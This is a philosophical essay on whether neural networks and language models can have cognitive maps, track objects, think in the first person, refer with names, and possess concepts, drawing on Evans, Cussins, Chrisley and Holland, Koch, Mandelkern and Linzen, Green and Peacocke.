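Cussins instead bases objectivity on the coordination of several frames, which also allows a thinker to correct them. For example, a map can reveal a wrong turn in a friend's directions to a house. A visitor can also correct the map if the house turns out to be where the friend said and not where the map showed it. Cussins places this ability below the level of concepts, in the skills people use to find their way.

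But coordination alone cannot be enough. A reader of a fantasy novel can reconcile its map with the journeys in the text, and even discover that the map is wrong, but this does not make the places real. Cussins can reply that the thinker and the object must also share an environment in which the thinker could act. His account depends heavily on this condition, which will be the hardest one for a system trained only on text to meet.

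### Whether a rat has an objective map

Evidence from the brain suggests that animals without language have maps of this sort. O'Keefe (1994), in *Cognitive Maps, Time and Causality*, distinguishes three ways an animal can get about: heading for a landmark, making a learned response such as turning left at a corner, or using a map. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus are active only when the rat is in a particular location. Cells in a neighbouring region register which way it is facing. Rats with damage to the hippocampus cannot learn to find a platform hidden underwater in a pool, but they have no trouble if the platform is visible.

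O'Keefe calls the rat's map objective because it represents the environment as stable and independent of the animal's actions and purposes. The philosopher John Campbell disagreed. He pointed out that the rat computes the map from where it is and how it has moved, and he thought that the rat's goals pervade the map. On the point about goals, O'Keefe answers that animals explore new places out of curiosity and can map an area that contains nothing they need.

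He concedes more about viewpoint. The focus of a rat's map shifts as the rat moves. He speculates that in other animals the brain might suppress the movement and shift only the focus, so that the animal could represent a place from a position it does not occupy. On Evans's account this would be a significant gain, because the animal would have begun to separate the layout of the world from its own position.

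### The Connectionist Navigational Map

Chrisley and Holland (1994), in *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology*, built a neural network to study how such a separation might develop. Drawing on Cussins's work, they called a representation objective if, for example, it presents a thing as able to exist unperceived.

Their simulated world was a grid of nine by nine places. Each of the 81 places had a "sensation" of four binary digits, such as 1001. There are only 16 such patterns, so many places felt the same. The simulated agent always faced north and could move to any of the eight adjacent places. The network, which Chrisley and Holland called the Connectionist Navigational Map, combined two mappings:

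- **T** takes a code for the current place and a move, and produces a code for the next place.
- **D** takes a code for a place and produces a prediction of the sensation there.

The network developed its own place codes during training, each a list of five numbers. If *a* is the code for the starting place, the predicted sensation after moving north and then east is D(T(T(*a*, north), east)). The network never received its current sensation as input, so it had to rely on its codes to keep track of where it was.

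The agent made one journey of about thirty moves, starting and ending at home, and stored its moves and sensations. The network then learned from this record. The researchers gave it an arbitrary code for home, ran it through the moves and adjusted its weights to reduce the errors in its predictions. After every six passes, they ran it again to generate new codes. They continued until it predicted the whole route, which took 16,330 passes on average.

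Holland found that the network developed similar codes for different places if they had the same sensation. D has to produce the same output for both places, and the easiest way to achieve this is to give D similar inputs. In an earlier study, Chrisley had noticed that when a route crossed itself, the network often developed similar codes for the two visits to the crossing, which looked like the beginning of a stable representation of a place. Holland's result means that some of this apparent progress towards objectivity was only a tendency to treat places with the same sensation as one.

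People do not usually make this mistake. In Chrisley and Holland's example, a man leaves a lecture theatre in Sweden, and his colleagues redecorate it to look like one he knows in Brighton. When he returns, he wonders why the room has changed and does not conclude that he is in Brighton.

Chrisley and Holland said that the network represents a place *systematically* to the extent that it uses one code, or codes that work alike, whenever the agent is at that place and never when it is elsewhere. They chose two places, A and B, that both produced the sensation 1001 but had different neighbours. Moving north led to the sensation 0100 from A and 1111 from B. Every route passed through each place four times.

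To compare two codes, they asked what the network would predict from each code after each of the eight moves. One version of the comparison counted the percentage of these predictions that matched. The score for a route was then:

*systematicity = average match between codes for the same place − average match between codes for different places*

Four visits to each place gave six pairs of codes for A, six for B and sixteen that combined A with B. If codes for the same place matched on 75 per cent of predictions and codes for different places on 25 per cent, the score would be 50. A negative score means that codes for different places matched more than codes for the same place did.

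They compared predictions because the distance between two codes, which are lists of numbers, proved unreliable. In one route, a code was closer to a second code (a distance of 0.74) than to a third (0.87), but it matched the second on only 50 per cent of neighbouring predictions and the third on 62.5 per cent.

Chrisley and Holland expected the scores for the seven routes to depend on how the agent entered and left A and B. Leaving a place in several directions should make the codes for A and B differ, since one code cannot lead to both 0100 and 1111 after a move north. Always entering a place from the same direction should make its codes similar across visits.

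| Ways into each place | Ways out of each place | Routes tested | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Several | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Several | Several | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One | One | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Several | One | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The routes with one way in and several ways out produced the most systematic codes and perfect generalisation at A and B. The network could predict what would happen if the agent went south from A at a point in the journey where it had actually gone east. On any visit to A, it could use everything it had learned about the place on other visits, which a memorised list of moves would not have allowed.

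Chrisley and Holland had predicted that the route with several ways in and several ways out would rank second, but it did better only than the routes with several ways in and one way out, which had negative scores. They concluded that keeping the code for one place constant contributes more to the score than keeping the codes for two places different. They had also expected better codes if the agent entered A and B from different directions, but it did better when it entered both from the same direction.

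The results come from one small environment with one or two routes of each type, so the ranking may not hold more generally. The agent also generalised successfully only to moves it had already made. Chrisley and Holland left for future work whether it could predict a move south that it had never made, to a place it had reached by going east, south and west.

The network could compute what the agent would sense after moves it did not make, an ability O'Keefe only speculated about. But by Evans's standard it had only half of a cognitive map. After training, the agent's current sensation could not affect the network's place code, so if someone had moved the agent without giving the network this information, nothing the agent then sensed could have corrected the place code. The network also could not represent an object that might be first in one place and then in another.

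### Maps inside language models

A language model is trained on many sentences about where things are. If a probe could read the latitude and longitude of cities from the model's internal activity, this would show that the model had organised scattered remarks about roads, borders and journeys into something with the structure of a map. If the model also used that structure, moving Lisbon east of Madrid in its internal representation should correspondingly change its answers about directions, distances and routes.

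Holland's discovery suggests a harder test. Researchers could describe a building to a model one move at a time and include two rooms with the same description but different neighbours. As Chrisley and Holland did, they could then compare the model's internal states on several visits to each room by what the model predicts from there, as well as by how similar the numbers are. The model is tracking places, at least within that text, if the states for the two rooms stay distinct however the visitor enters, and descriptions if the states merge.

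Neither result would meet Evans's demand that the thinker be able to find itself on the map. Suppose a user tells a model that she is standing on a certain bridge, facing the sea, and asks what is on her left. A correct answer shows that the model can relate a map to a viewpoint, but the viewpoint is the user's. The model could do as well for a character crossing an invented city. The case would be different if the model controlled a robot, compared the camera's images with what it expected from the map, and revised its estimate of the robot's location when they disagreed. Cussins would also want the model to revise the map.

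### Following a thing out of sight

Suppose a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out the other side. A vision system that deletes its record of the ball when it disappears, and creates a new record when a ball reappears, has not kept track of the ball. A better system predicts the ball's path and links the two sightings. There is some reason to credit this system with a single continuing thought about *that ball*, because it could have directed a robot's arm to the right spot while the ball was hidden.

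However, a system can succeed at this task for different reasons. It might link two sightings because they look alike, because the timing fits, or because it represents one thing that was behind the sofa in between. Chrisley and Holland report that Mareschal and Plunkett built a neural network in 1994 that learned to predict the movement of objects and explained data about how infants come to understand that hidden things still exist. But Mareschal and Plunkett tested only the network's behaviour and did not analyse its internal representations.

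Changing the situation can separate these explanations. If two identical balls go behind the sofa at different speeds, the system cannot tell them apart by appearance and has to use their paths. If someone lifts the sofa and nothing is there, a system that represented a hidden ball should treat its absence as unexpected and look for it elsewhere, whereas one that merely waited for a matching shape would have no reason to. A system that passed such tests would satisfy Evans's practical condition for demonstrative thought more convincingly than one that correctly labels each frame of a video. It would still need to be able to think other things about the ball, as the Generality Constraint requires.

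### What a language model's "I" could pick out

A ticket machine can display the words "I am out of order". The word "I" may then refer to the machine by a rule of English, but the machine has no thought about itself. A language model's fluent use of "I" is no better evidence of such thought than the machine's display. On Evans's account, we should examine what information controls the model's "I"-sentences, what actions they lead to, and what thing, if any, both the information and the actions concern.

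That thing could be the set of weights, which a company can copy to many computers and use in thousands of conversations at once. It could also be the process that carries on a single conversation, or the character that the developers trained the model to present, which a different set of weights could present too.

The single conversation is the strongest candidate for what a model's "I" refers to. The model receives a record of the conversation that marks its own contributions. It can use the record to say "I suggested the earlier train" without first identifying who made the suggestion, much as a person does from memory. If it can also act, by sending messages or running programs, its "I"-sentences can guide those actions. It then fits the pattern Evans described, in which information about oneself arrives through a special channel and affects what one does.

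But a developer can insert words into the record as if the model had written them, or replace one model with another halfway through a conversation. The model's information about "itself" then comes through the same channel from several sources, and on Evans's view its "I" may refer to nothing. One could reply that a person with a planted false memory can still think "I", as long as their memories normally come from one life. Whether a model's "I" refers would then depend partly on how people usually run it.

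By contrast, what a model learned about itself in training depends on an identification, as the woman's knowledge of the torn coat did. Its training text may have included the fact that a certain product came out in May. To conclude "I came out in May", the model also needs the premise that it *is* that product. It could be wrong about this, for instance if the text contained conversations in which another product gave its own name.

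Evans also required a conception of oneself as one object among others. People meet this requirement by thinking of themselves as being somewhere. A conversation has no obvious place, since different computers may produce successive replies. Someone could argue that a conversation is not a material thing and that something other than place distinguishes it from other conversations, as position in a series distinguishes numbers. The model would then have to know what that distinguishing feature is, and what it would be for *this* conversation to be the one that has it. If Newstead's objection succeeds, the lack of a body does not by itself rule out such knowledge. If Evans is right that bodily knowledge is part of any first-person thought, a model that deals only in text has no first-person thoughts, and a robot with sensors in its own limbs is a better candidate.

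Researchers could test part of this by telling a model that the system in session 4071 will lose every message longer than fifty words, without mentioning that this is the model's own session. Later, while doing another task, the model would come across its session number in a file. If it started to write shorter messages only then, the discovery would have affected its behavior as realizing "I am Smith" affects someone who knows that Smith is in danger. To rule out imitation of such stories, the researchers could vary the threat and how the model learns its number, and check whether the same internal change causes each adjustment.

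## Names for objects known only through words

Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician who died in 1932. Most people who use his name know of him only from books and lectures and could not recognise him in a photograph. They therefore cannot think of him by seeing or recognising him, the ways of thinking of a thing that Evans explained through perception. A language model has had only text about him. If it writes "Peano taught in Turin", which is true, we can ask whether the word "Peano" refers to Peano and whether the model is thinking of him. Evans gives reasons to keep these questions separate, and most recent arguments about language models concern only the first.

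### How a name travels

In Kripke's picture, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker in a chain. A speaker at the far end refers to the person the chain leads back to, even if the speaker could not tell him from anybody else. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, divides the account into two parts. Someone first fixes the name's reference, either with the bearer present or by giving a description, and other speakers then pass the name on. Kripke added that whoever receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not continued the chain.

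Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue for this picture with the case of Luke, a logic student. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which claims that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. If a name referred to whoever best fits the speaker's information, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and Luke would be right when he repeated the sentence. But he says something false about Peano. Likewise, if Luke guesses that Peano taught in Turin, he is right because Peano taught there, regardless of where Gödel taught.

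### Producers and consumers

Evans could agree that Luke's word refers to Peano. He explained such cases by distinguishing producers from consumers in the practice of using a name. Producers know the bearer and can identify him as the person with that name, while consumers only pick up the name from others. Peano's colleagues and students in Turin were producers, and Luke is a consumer. Consumers rely on the connection producers made between the name and the man, so "Peano" can still refer to him now that everyone who knew him is dead.

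As Koch explains it, Evans had earlier argued that Kripke picked the wrong causal connection. For Evans, the relevant connection is between an object and the information people associate with a name, and the name refers to the "dominant causal source" of that information. Suppose an archivist long ago mixed up Peano's papers with a neighbour's, and almost everything people now believe "about Peano" comes from the neighbour's papers. Kripke's chain still leads to Peano, since nobody meant to change how they used the name. On Evans's proposal, the name may by now refer to the neighbour.

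Neither account implies that using a name is enough to think about its bearer. On Evans's view, Kripke's speaker could refer to Feynman by name but could not think about him, because he did not meet Russell's Principle. So when Luke says "Peano taught in Turin", he has said something about Peano, but whether he has a thought about Peano is a separate question.

Luke probably can have one, because he can think of Peano as the man the writer of that sentence was referring to, which distinguishes Peano from everyone else. To do this, he needs some understanding of what names are and of the people who use them.

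### The history of a model's words

Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke's text message with a trail that ants happen to leave in the sand, in the shape of the same English sentence. The ants have said nothing. Luke has no experience of Peano, but his words differ from the ants' trail because of their history. Although a language model receives only strings of symbols, and their arrangement does not determine what they stand for, the strings in its training text have such a history too, because people who were referring to Peano wrote them. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough to make the model's "Peano", unlike the ants', refer to Peano, whether or not the model has any access to that history.

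The question then is whether a model belongs to our speech community as Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled this, but they answer some reasons for doubt. If members must be disposed to draw certain inferences, such as that somebody who taught in Turin was a person, this should be no special obstacle for a model, which learns relations between words. Members may also need certain intentions, though Luke's case shows that they need not intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs. A weaker and more plausible requirement is that they implicitly intend to use the word as the community does. Small children manage this without being able to explain it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have this intention.

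They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen that displays text. He gradually learns to write sensible messages, and if he writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, most people would say that he has referred to Peano. The example is good evidence that reference doesn't require sensory contact with the world. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy has a human brain and we naturally assume that he understands, wonders and intends. Our willingness to say that his words refer may depend on that assumption.

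### Training in place of intention

Koch argues that a name produced by a language model can refer without any intention on the model's part. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, so his case does not depend on their having implicit intentions.

Koch distinguishes acquiring a name from using it later. People usually use names automatically, without intending anything in particular about reference. Later uses therefore require only that the speaker not intend to depart from the established use, which is trivially true of a system without intentions. Acquiring a name requires more, because something must ensure that the newcomer will use it as others have. In people this is an intention, and Koch argues that in a model it is training, which adjusts the network until it uses words as the texts use them. On his view, "Peano" in a model's sentence "Peano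 taught in Turin" refers to the same man as "Peano" in the biographies and lecture notes the model learned from.

This is a claim about *semantic reference* (what a word stands for), not *speaker's reference* (what someone means to pick out by using it). Koch is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that a model itself refers to whatever its words refer to, but does not argue for it.

Koch says that Kripke's condition was meant to exclude cases like the aardvark, and that developers build models so that these cases cannot occur. The second claim seems too strong. A user can tell a model that she has an aardvark called Peano, and the model may then write "Peano is asleep". Koch can reply that the user started a new chain and the model joined it for the length of the conversation. This is plausible, but then the model's ability to follow the conversation keeps the reference constant, and its training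 contributes only indirectly.

### Green's more direct argument

Replying to Koch in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green objects to the claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts do. A model represents words as points in a mathematical space based on their distribution in the training text, and Green sees no good reason to think that people learn words this way. People and models also do different things with words. For example, one of the texts might record somebody looking at a beach ball and describing it as red, but a model without perception cannot look at a ball and describe what it sees.

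Koch might need only the weaker claim that training preserves what names refer to. But Green thinks there is an easier way to show that models use language. He draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a *phatic act*, which is uttering words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green could perform one by saying "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means, as long as he was sensitive to the sentence's noun-verb structure. He would still have uttered real words with their usual meaning. Dust that settled in the same shape would contain no words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern.

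Green concludes from good evidence of language models' sensitivity to grammar that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their standard meanings. This conclusion applies to every word in "Peano taught in Turin", including "in", which did not get its meaning through a naming ceremony. It doesn't imply that the model knows what the sentence means.

Green's argument is simpler than Koch's, but it may also rely on the causal history of the model's words. The model's sensitivity to grammar explains why its output is a sentence, but not why the sentence is in English rather than some other possible language with the same grammar, in which "Peano" names a river. The obvious explanation is that the model learned from text by English speakers, which is part of the causal history of its words.

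### Wheeler's appeal to design

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, the philosopher Samuel Wheeler rejects the chain altogether. He says that training uses the texts only as data about which words follow which, and not as sentences in which somebody refers to somebody, much as one might count how often "and" occurs in a shelf of philosophy books without caring what the books are about.

Wheeler thinks the model's sentences can still be true because of what its designers intended. He and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account and get automatic messages from their bank addressed to "Samuel". Each message is about one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The shared purposes of the bank and its customers connect the name with the right person. Similarly, a thermostat that shows the temperature displays a truth without intending anything. On this view, the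 model's sentence "Peano taught in Turin" is true because engineers designed the model to give true answers and succeeded. Wheeler agrees with Koch that the human origin of the training text matters. He thinks that if an exact duplicate of the model came into existence by accident, its outputs would not be true.

Part of Wheeler's evidence is weak. He asked ChatGPT how it works and relied on its answer, although he admits it would be crazy to suppose that it can introspect. His positive account also has a problem with Luke's mistake. Wheeler suggests that a model in effect treats a name as a set of descriptions. If so, a model that had learned only the false sentence about Peano would seem to be referring to Gödel, and the sentence would be true when the model repeated it. Wheeler could say that the designers intended names to keep their ordinary reference, but then the history of the name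 would determine what it refers to, which he denied.

### Copying and recombining

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a machine with no beliefs or intentions could write meaningful sentences that nobody had written before. They defend a view they call *bibliotechnism*, which holds that language models, like libraries and printing presses, only pass on what people have already produced.

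They start with the example of a page about Shakespeare that blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, but its reference is *derivative* because it depends on the author's original. A program that picked single words at random from a library would also produce names with derivative reference. But if it happened to produce "Peano taught in Turin", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only luck put the words together.

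A program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names might turn "Gödel taught in Vienna" into "Peano taught in Turin". Lederman and Mahowald would count this as a meaningful sentence even if nobody had ever written it. The names get their reference from earlier uses, and the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence. They suggest that language models do something similar on a larger scale. Since a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense, they propose that models are sensitive to whether text is *intelligible*, meaning that someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language.

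### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all these views. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models cannot have those intentions and attitudes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the premise about intentions with examples of ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to mean that. Most people still judge that she said something false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. They then generalise. Any series of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker has to pick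 out the conventions of one of them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about part of a car in British English. The speaker need not think about conventions explicitly. Sita's intention may consist in her being led to speak by a thought containing her concept of the animal.

For the premise about models, they point out that a model's software splits text into tokens that are often not words, and gives "bat" the same numerical code whatever it means. The same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so they doubt that anything in the network marks its numbers as standing for words. Training also rewards only predicting tokens. They argue that a model has stored only statistics about tokens, whereas a person giving directions across New York draws on memories of places and trains.

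If they are right, the model's sentence "Peano taught in Turin" is neither true nor false. Readers give it an *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. This pretence is useful because people often learn truths through it.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, worry about how such views affect the way people check what models write. If "Peano taught in Bologna" means nothing when a model produces it, the sentence is false only under the interpretations that readers give it, which makes readers responsible for its truth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this, since readers can still check the sentence as they would interpret it. Baggio and Murphy don't side with Mandelkern and Linzen either. They think that causal histories suit proper names but not words like "democracy" or "here", and that, strictly speaking, it is people who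 refer, not words. They suggest that the characters a model plays, more than the model itself, might count as members of a linguistic community.

### How well the premises hold up

Green, who had already criticised a similar argument, argues that words can have a meaning in a language even when nobody means anything by them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that something must still determine which language the words belong to. But their examples show only that a speaker's intention can determine this. Where there is no speaker, the history of the words might determine it instead. They admit that if Sita repeats an ambiguous report without knowing which kind of bat it was about, the original speaker's intention determines what she has said.

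Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to Mandelkern and Linzen that deferring to other speakers itself takes an intention, as Kripke's aardvark example shows. Koch's proposal about training responds to this point by giving the intention's role to something else. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider a view that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adapted from Evans, on which a system's "Peano" refers to the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. They object that a model has no information about Peano, only about tokens, and that not every effect represents its cause. This objection assumes much of what the premise about models is supposed to establish, so their case depends mostly on that premise.

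Some of the support for it is mistaken. The code for "bat" is the same everywhere only until the network processes the context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model, in which the states for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. The point about tokens is not strong either, since a child also has to find the words in an unbroken stream of sound. We can infer little about a network that has learned English from the fact that the same type of network could have learned about proteins. It is harder to settle whether the states that separate the two senses of "bat" are about animals and sports equipment or only about two patterns in text.

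Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against derivative meaning by imagining a community whose language has the grammar of English but a very different interpretation. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model would learn exactly the same weights from them, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility. But a photocopier also makes the same marks whichever language is on the page, and they agree that photocopies have meaning. They would have to show that recombining text, as a model does, loses the meaning that copying preserves. It is hard to see at what point a short sentence about where Peano taught would lose its meaning.

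### Names that a model coins

Suppose a user asks a model to write and name a small program that checks proofs in Peano arithmetic. The model names it "Zerilla" and later outputs, "Zerilla rejects the third proof." This sentence seems to be about that program. But the program did not exist when the training text was written, so the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem* and consider it a serious challenge to bibliotechnism, although they defend bibliotechnism's account of novel sentences.

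If the model had beliefs, desires and intentions, it could name things as people do, and the problem would be easy to solve. According to *interpretationism*, a system has such attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system need not be conscious or have a particular internal state that corresponds to each belief. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretationism is true, the way models use new names is evidence that the models have attitudes, but they do not argue for interpretationism itself.

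The name can be explained without attributing attitudes to the model. Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name by a description, such as "the program above", and that users could then adopt the name. Perhaps "Zerilla" first refers when the user starts to use it. But if the user runs the program and finds that it rejects the third proof, the model's report seems to have been true before the user adopted the name. Wheeler's appeal to design handles this better. A hospital's computer may label a new blood sample "K482", and the label refers to that sample before anyone has read it, because people set up the system to label samples. Nobody concludes from this that the computer has beliefs. A model's names are less regimented, since its designers did not plan for each kind of thing it might name, but the example shows that a system can introduce a name that refers without being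 a thinker itself.

### From words to thoughts

Koch's argument and Green's can both succeed without showing that a model thinks of Peano, because Koch assumes that it has no thoughts and Green requires only sensitivity to grammar. The same is true of Wheeler's appeal to design and of derivative meaning. Evans could accept any of these accounts of the word "Peano" and still say that the model, like Kripke's speaker, does not know whom it is talking about. Mandelkern and Linzen come closer to his concern when they discuss the implicit intention to follow a community's use of a name, but a speaker may have that intention without knowing whom the name refers to.

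The premise that models lack the relevant attitudes bears on whether they can think about Peano. If models cannot have concepts of people and places, they cannot think that Peano taught in Turin, even if meaning does not require intentions. Interpretationism could support crediting models with such thoughts on the basis of their behaviour. Evans would not accept that standard, because he required a single ability to underlie the various thoughts about Peano, and behaviour alone cannot guarantee that.

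A model could perhaps meet Evans's requirement in the way Luke can, by thinking of Peano as the man whom certain writers called "Peano". To test for this, researchers could tell a model that two mathematicians shared the name and that some of the sources had confused them. A model that worked out which writer had met which man, and moved claims from one man to the other accordingly, would be treating the name as something people use to talk about a person, whereas one that only attached the label "Peano" to one more fact would be handling a word. Success would still leave open whether the model had grasped what it is to be a person at a particular place and time.

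The invented program is an easier case because a program differs from other programs by its text, not its location, and the model has the whole text of Zerilla in its context. It can tell Zerilla from every other program, change a line and predict what the new version will do. This puts the model in the position of a producer for the name "Zerilla", while it can be at most a consumer of Peano's name.

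## Peacocke's possession conditions

A model that can tell its program Zerilla from every other program needs further concepts to think anything interesting about it. To think that Zerilla is short and reliable, for example, the model needs the concept *and*, which doesn't pick out any object. *And* is also the clearest example of how the possession conditions in Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* work.

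### The form of a possession condition

Peacocke puts his accounts of the simplest concepts in one form:

*Concept F is the unique concept C to possess which a thinker must meet condition A(C).*

F is the concept we want to explain. C works like the unknown in an equation, and A(C) describes what a thinker must do, or be disposed to do, with thoughts that contain C. The account succeeds if exactly one concept fits the description.

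Peacocke's account of *red* does not use the word "red" to describe what the thinker believes, wants or judges. Nobody can believe that something is red without already having the concept, so an account that used the word this way would explain nothing. It uses the unknown C instead, and might say that a thinker who sees a red thing in good light is disposed to judge that it is C. The account can still call the thing itself red, since an animal with no concepts can look at a red thing. As Ludwig explains in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* (1994), Peacocke wants to say what it takes to have the concept without assuming that the thinker already has it, not to define *red* in other terms.

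Philosophers with quite different theories share this aim. In *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, Bealer (1998) explains concept possession by a reliable pattern in a person's intuitions, and he too says the challenge is to find an analysis that is non-circular and fully general.

Some concepts can only be learned together. In Newton's mechanics, a body's mass determines how much a given force accelerates it, so nobody could grasp either *mass* or *force* without the other. If the possession condition for each concept mentioned the thinker's beliefs about the other, each condition would assume what the other was supposed to explain. Peacocke calls such a group of concepts a local holism, and he avoids this circularity by defining its members together. *Mass* and *force* are the unique pair of concepts C₁ and C₂ such that a thinker must meet a single condition A(C₁, C₂) to possess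 them, much as two equations can fix two unknowns that neither equation fixes alone. So we could not test whether a person or a machine has the concept of mass without also testing for the concept of force.

### Conjunction

Peacocke's condition for conjunction, the concept that "and" expresses between sentences, mentions three forms of inference:

1. from *p* and *q*, as separate premises, to *p C q*
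2. from *p C q* to *p*
3. from *p C q* to *q*

Peacocke defines conjunction as the unique concept C that a thinker can possess only if she finds inferences of certain forms *primitively compelling*, and finds them so because they have those forms. Suppose a woman believes that the dog is brown and that the cat is asleep. If she has the concept, she will find it compelling to conclude that the dog is brown and the cat is asleep. She will find the same step equally compelling when the subject is tax or the weather, because she is responding to the form these inferences share.

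An inference is primitively compelling for a thinker if it meets three requirements. First, she finds it compelling. Second, this is not because she has derived it from other premises or principles. Third, she can have the concept without treating the inference's correctness as depending on anything else. A student who accepts each step only after looking it up in a logic textbook fails the second requirement.

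Ludwig notices that these requirements explain "primitively" but not "compelling", an omission that matters for machines. An AND gate in a computer chip outputs a 1 exactly when both its inputs are 1, so its behaviour matches conjunction. But the gate makes no judgements, and it would be strange to say that it found anything compelling. A program that writes down *p* whenever it has stored *p C q* does more than the gate, but Peacocke's definition leaves open whether that is enough to possess the concept.

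### From inferences to a truth table

A possession condition describes how a thinker uses a concept. Whether thoughts containing the concept are true also depends on what it refers to. Peacocke calls the link between a concept's possession condition and its referent a *determination theory*. Conjunction refers to a truth function, a rule that takes the truth or falsity of *p* and *q* and gives that of *p C q*. The determination theory selects the function that makes all three forms of inference preserve truth, so they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

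This requirement is enough to work out the whole truth table:

| *p* | *q* | What the inferences require | *p C q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | Form 1 starts from two truths, so its conclusion must be true. | true |
| true | false | If *p C q* were true, form 3 would lead from a truth to the falsehood *q*. | false |
| false | true | If *p C q* were true, form 2 would lead from a truth to the falsehood *p*. | false |
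| false | false | If *p C q* were true, forms 2 and 3 would both lead to falsehoods. | false |

The result is the ordinary truth table for "and", derived without using that table to describe the thinker. All three forms are necessary. Without form 1, the first row would be open, and a function that made *p C q* false in every case would still fit the other two forms. Without form 3, the second row would be open, and *p C q* could have the same truth value as *p* regardless of *q*.

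"Or" is a little harder because the obvious inferences, from *p* to "*p* or *q*" and from *q* to "*p* or *q*", settle only the three rows of the truth table in which at least one part is true. Both inferences would also preserve truth if "*p* or *q*" were true in every row. Reasoning by cases settles the last row. If a conclusion follows from *p* and also from *q*, it follows from "*p* or *q*". Since *p* follows from itself, it follows from "*p* or *p*", so "*p* or *p*" must be false when *p* is false. A thinker who made only the obvious inferences would therefore not have shown that they had the concept *or*.

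For concepts in general, the determination theory assigns a referent that makes the belief-forming practices in the possession condition correct. For a concept such as *red*, the referent depends partly on the world. Ludwig thinks "correct" is too strict if it means that the beliefs are always true, since an experience can make a belief rational without guaranteeing its truth. He suggests requiring only that the referent make the thinker's practices rational.

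Ludwig also doubts that Peacocke's theory will usually give a unique answer. If we describe a person's concepts only by their roles, the theory needs exactly one assignment of referents to make the person rational. Ludwig finds this extremely implausible and says that Peacocke gives no argument for it. We can prove uniqueness for conjunction from the truth table, because no other truth function meets the requirement, but there is no comparable proof for *dog* or *democracy*.

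Peacocke adds that meeting a concept's possession condition amounts to knowing what it is for something to be the concept's referent. His explanation of the Generality Constraint relied on this claim. Ludwig points out that the explanation needs nothing else from the theory. It would still work if nobody managed to state a non-circular possession condition, so the objections to such conditions do not affect Peacocke's argument for recombination.

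### A connective with no referent

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a connective called "tonk" to make trouble for the view that rules of inference are enough to give a word a meaning. It has two rules:

- from *p*, infer *p tonk q*
- from *p tonk q*, infer *q*

The first rule resembles one for "or" and the second resembles one for "and". Anyone who accepted both could prove anything from any premise. For example, the first rule lets us infer "The dog is brown tonk the moon is made of cheese" from "The dog is brown", and the second then lets us infer that the moon is made of cheese.

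The determination theory shows where tonk goes wrong. When *p* is true and *q* is false, *p tonk q* must be true because the first rule derives it from a truth, and false because the second rule derives a falsehood from it. No truth function can give both values, so there is nothing for "tonk" to refer to. On Peacocke's account, a person who found both inferences compelling would have a peculiar habit of inference without having a concept. The last chapter of his book discusses such illusions of content, in which someone seems to have a thought but no such thought exists, using the hypothesis of absolute space as an example.

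Hale and Wright (2001), in *Implicit Definition and the a Priori*, discuss the corresponding demands, including existence and uniqueness, on defining a term by how we are to use it. Tonk fails existence. A connective with forms 2 and 3 but without form 1 fails uniqueness, since at least two truth functions fit it.

We could easily train a language model to apply both of Prior's rules for "tonk" in grammatical sentences. It would use "tonk" as fluently as "and", but the rules would still leave "tonk" with nothing to refer to. If Peacocke is right, neither a machine nor a person can have a concept just by making inferences in a consistent pattern, because some referent must also be able to make those inferences correct.

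### Fodor on which inferences matter

In his review in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor argued against Peacocke that we identify a concept by saying what it is a concept *of*, as he supposed Descartes, Hume or Mill would have done. On Fodor's view, to have the concept *dog* is to be able to think about dogs. Someone who has it will usually also be able to recognise some dogs and draw conclusions about them, but these abilities are consequences of having the concept. Explaining the concept therefore means explaining how something in the mind represents dogs. Fodor developed a view called informational atomism. According to Horsey's *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts* (2006), part of this view is that a concept's content consists entirely in lawlike relations between mind and world.

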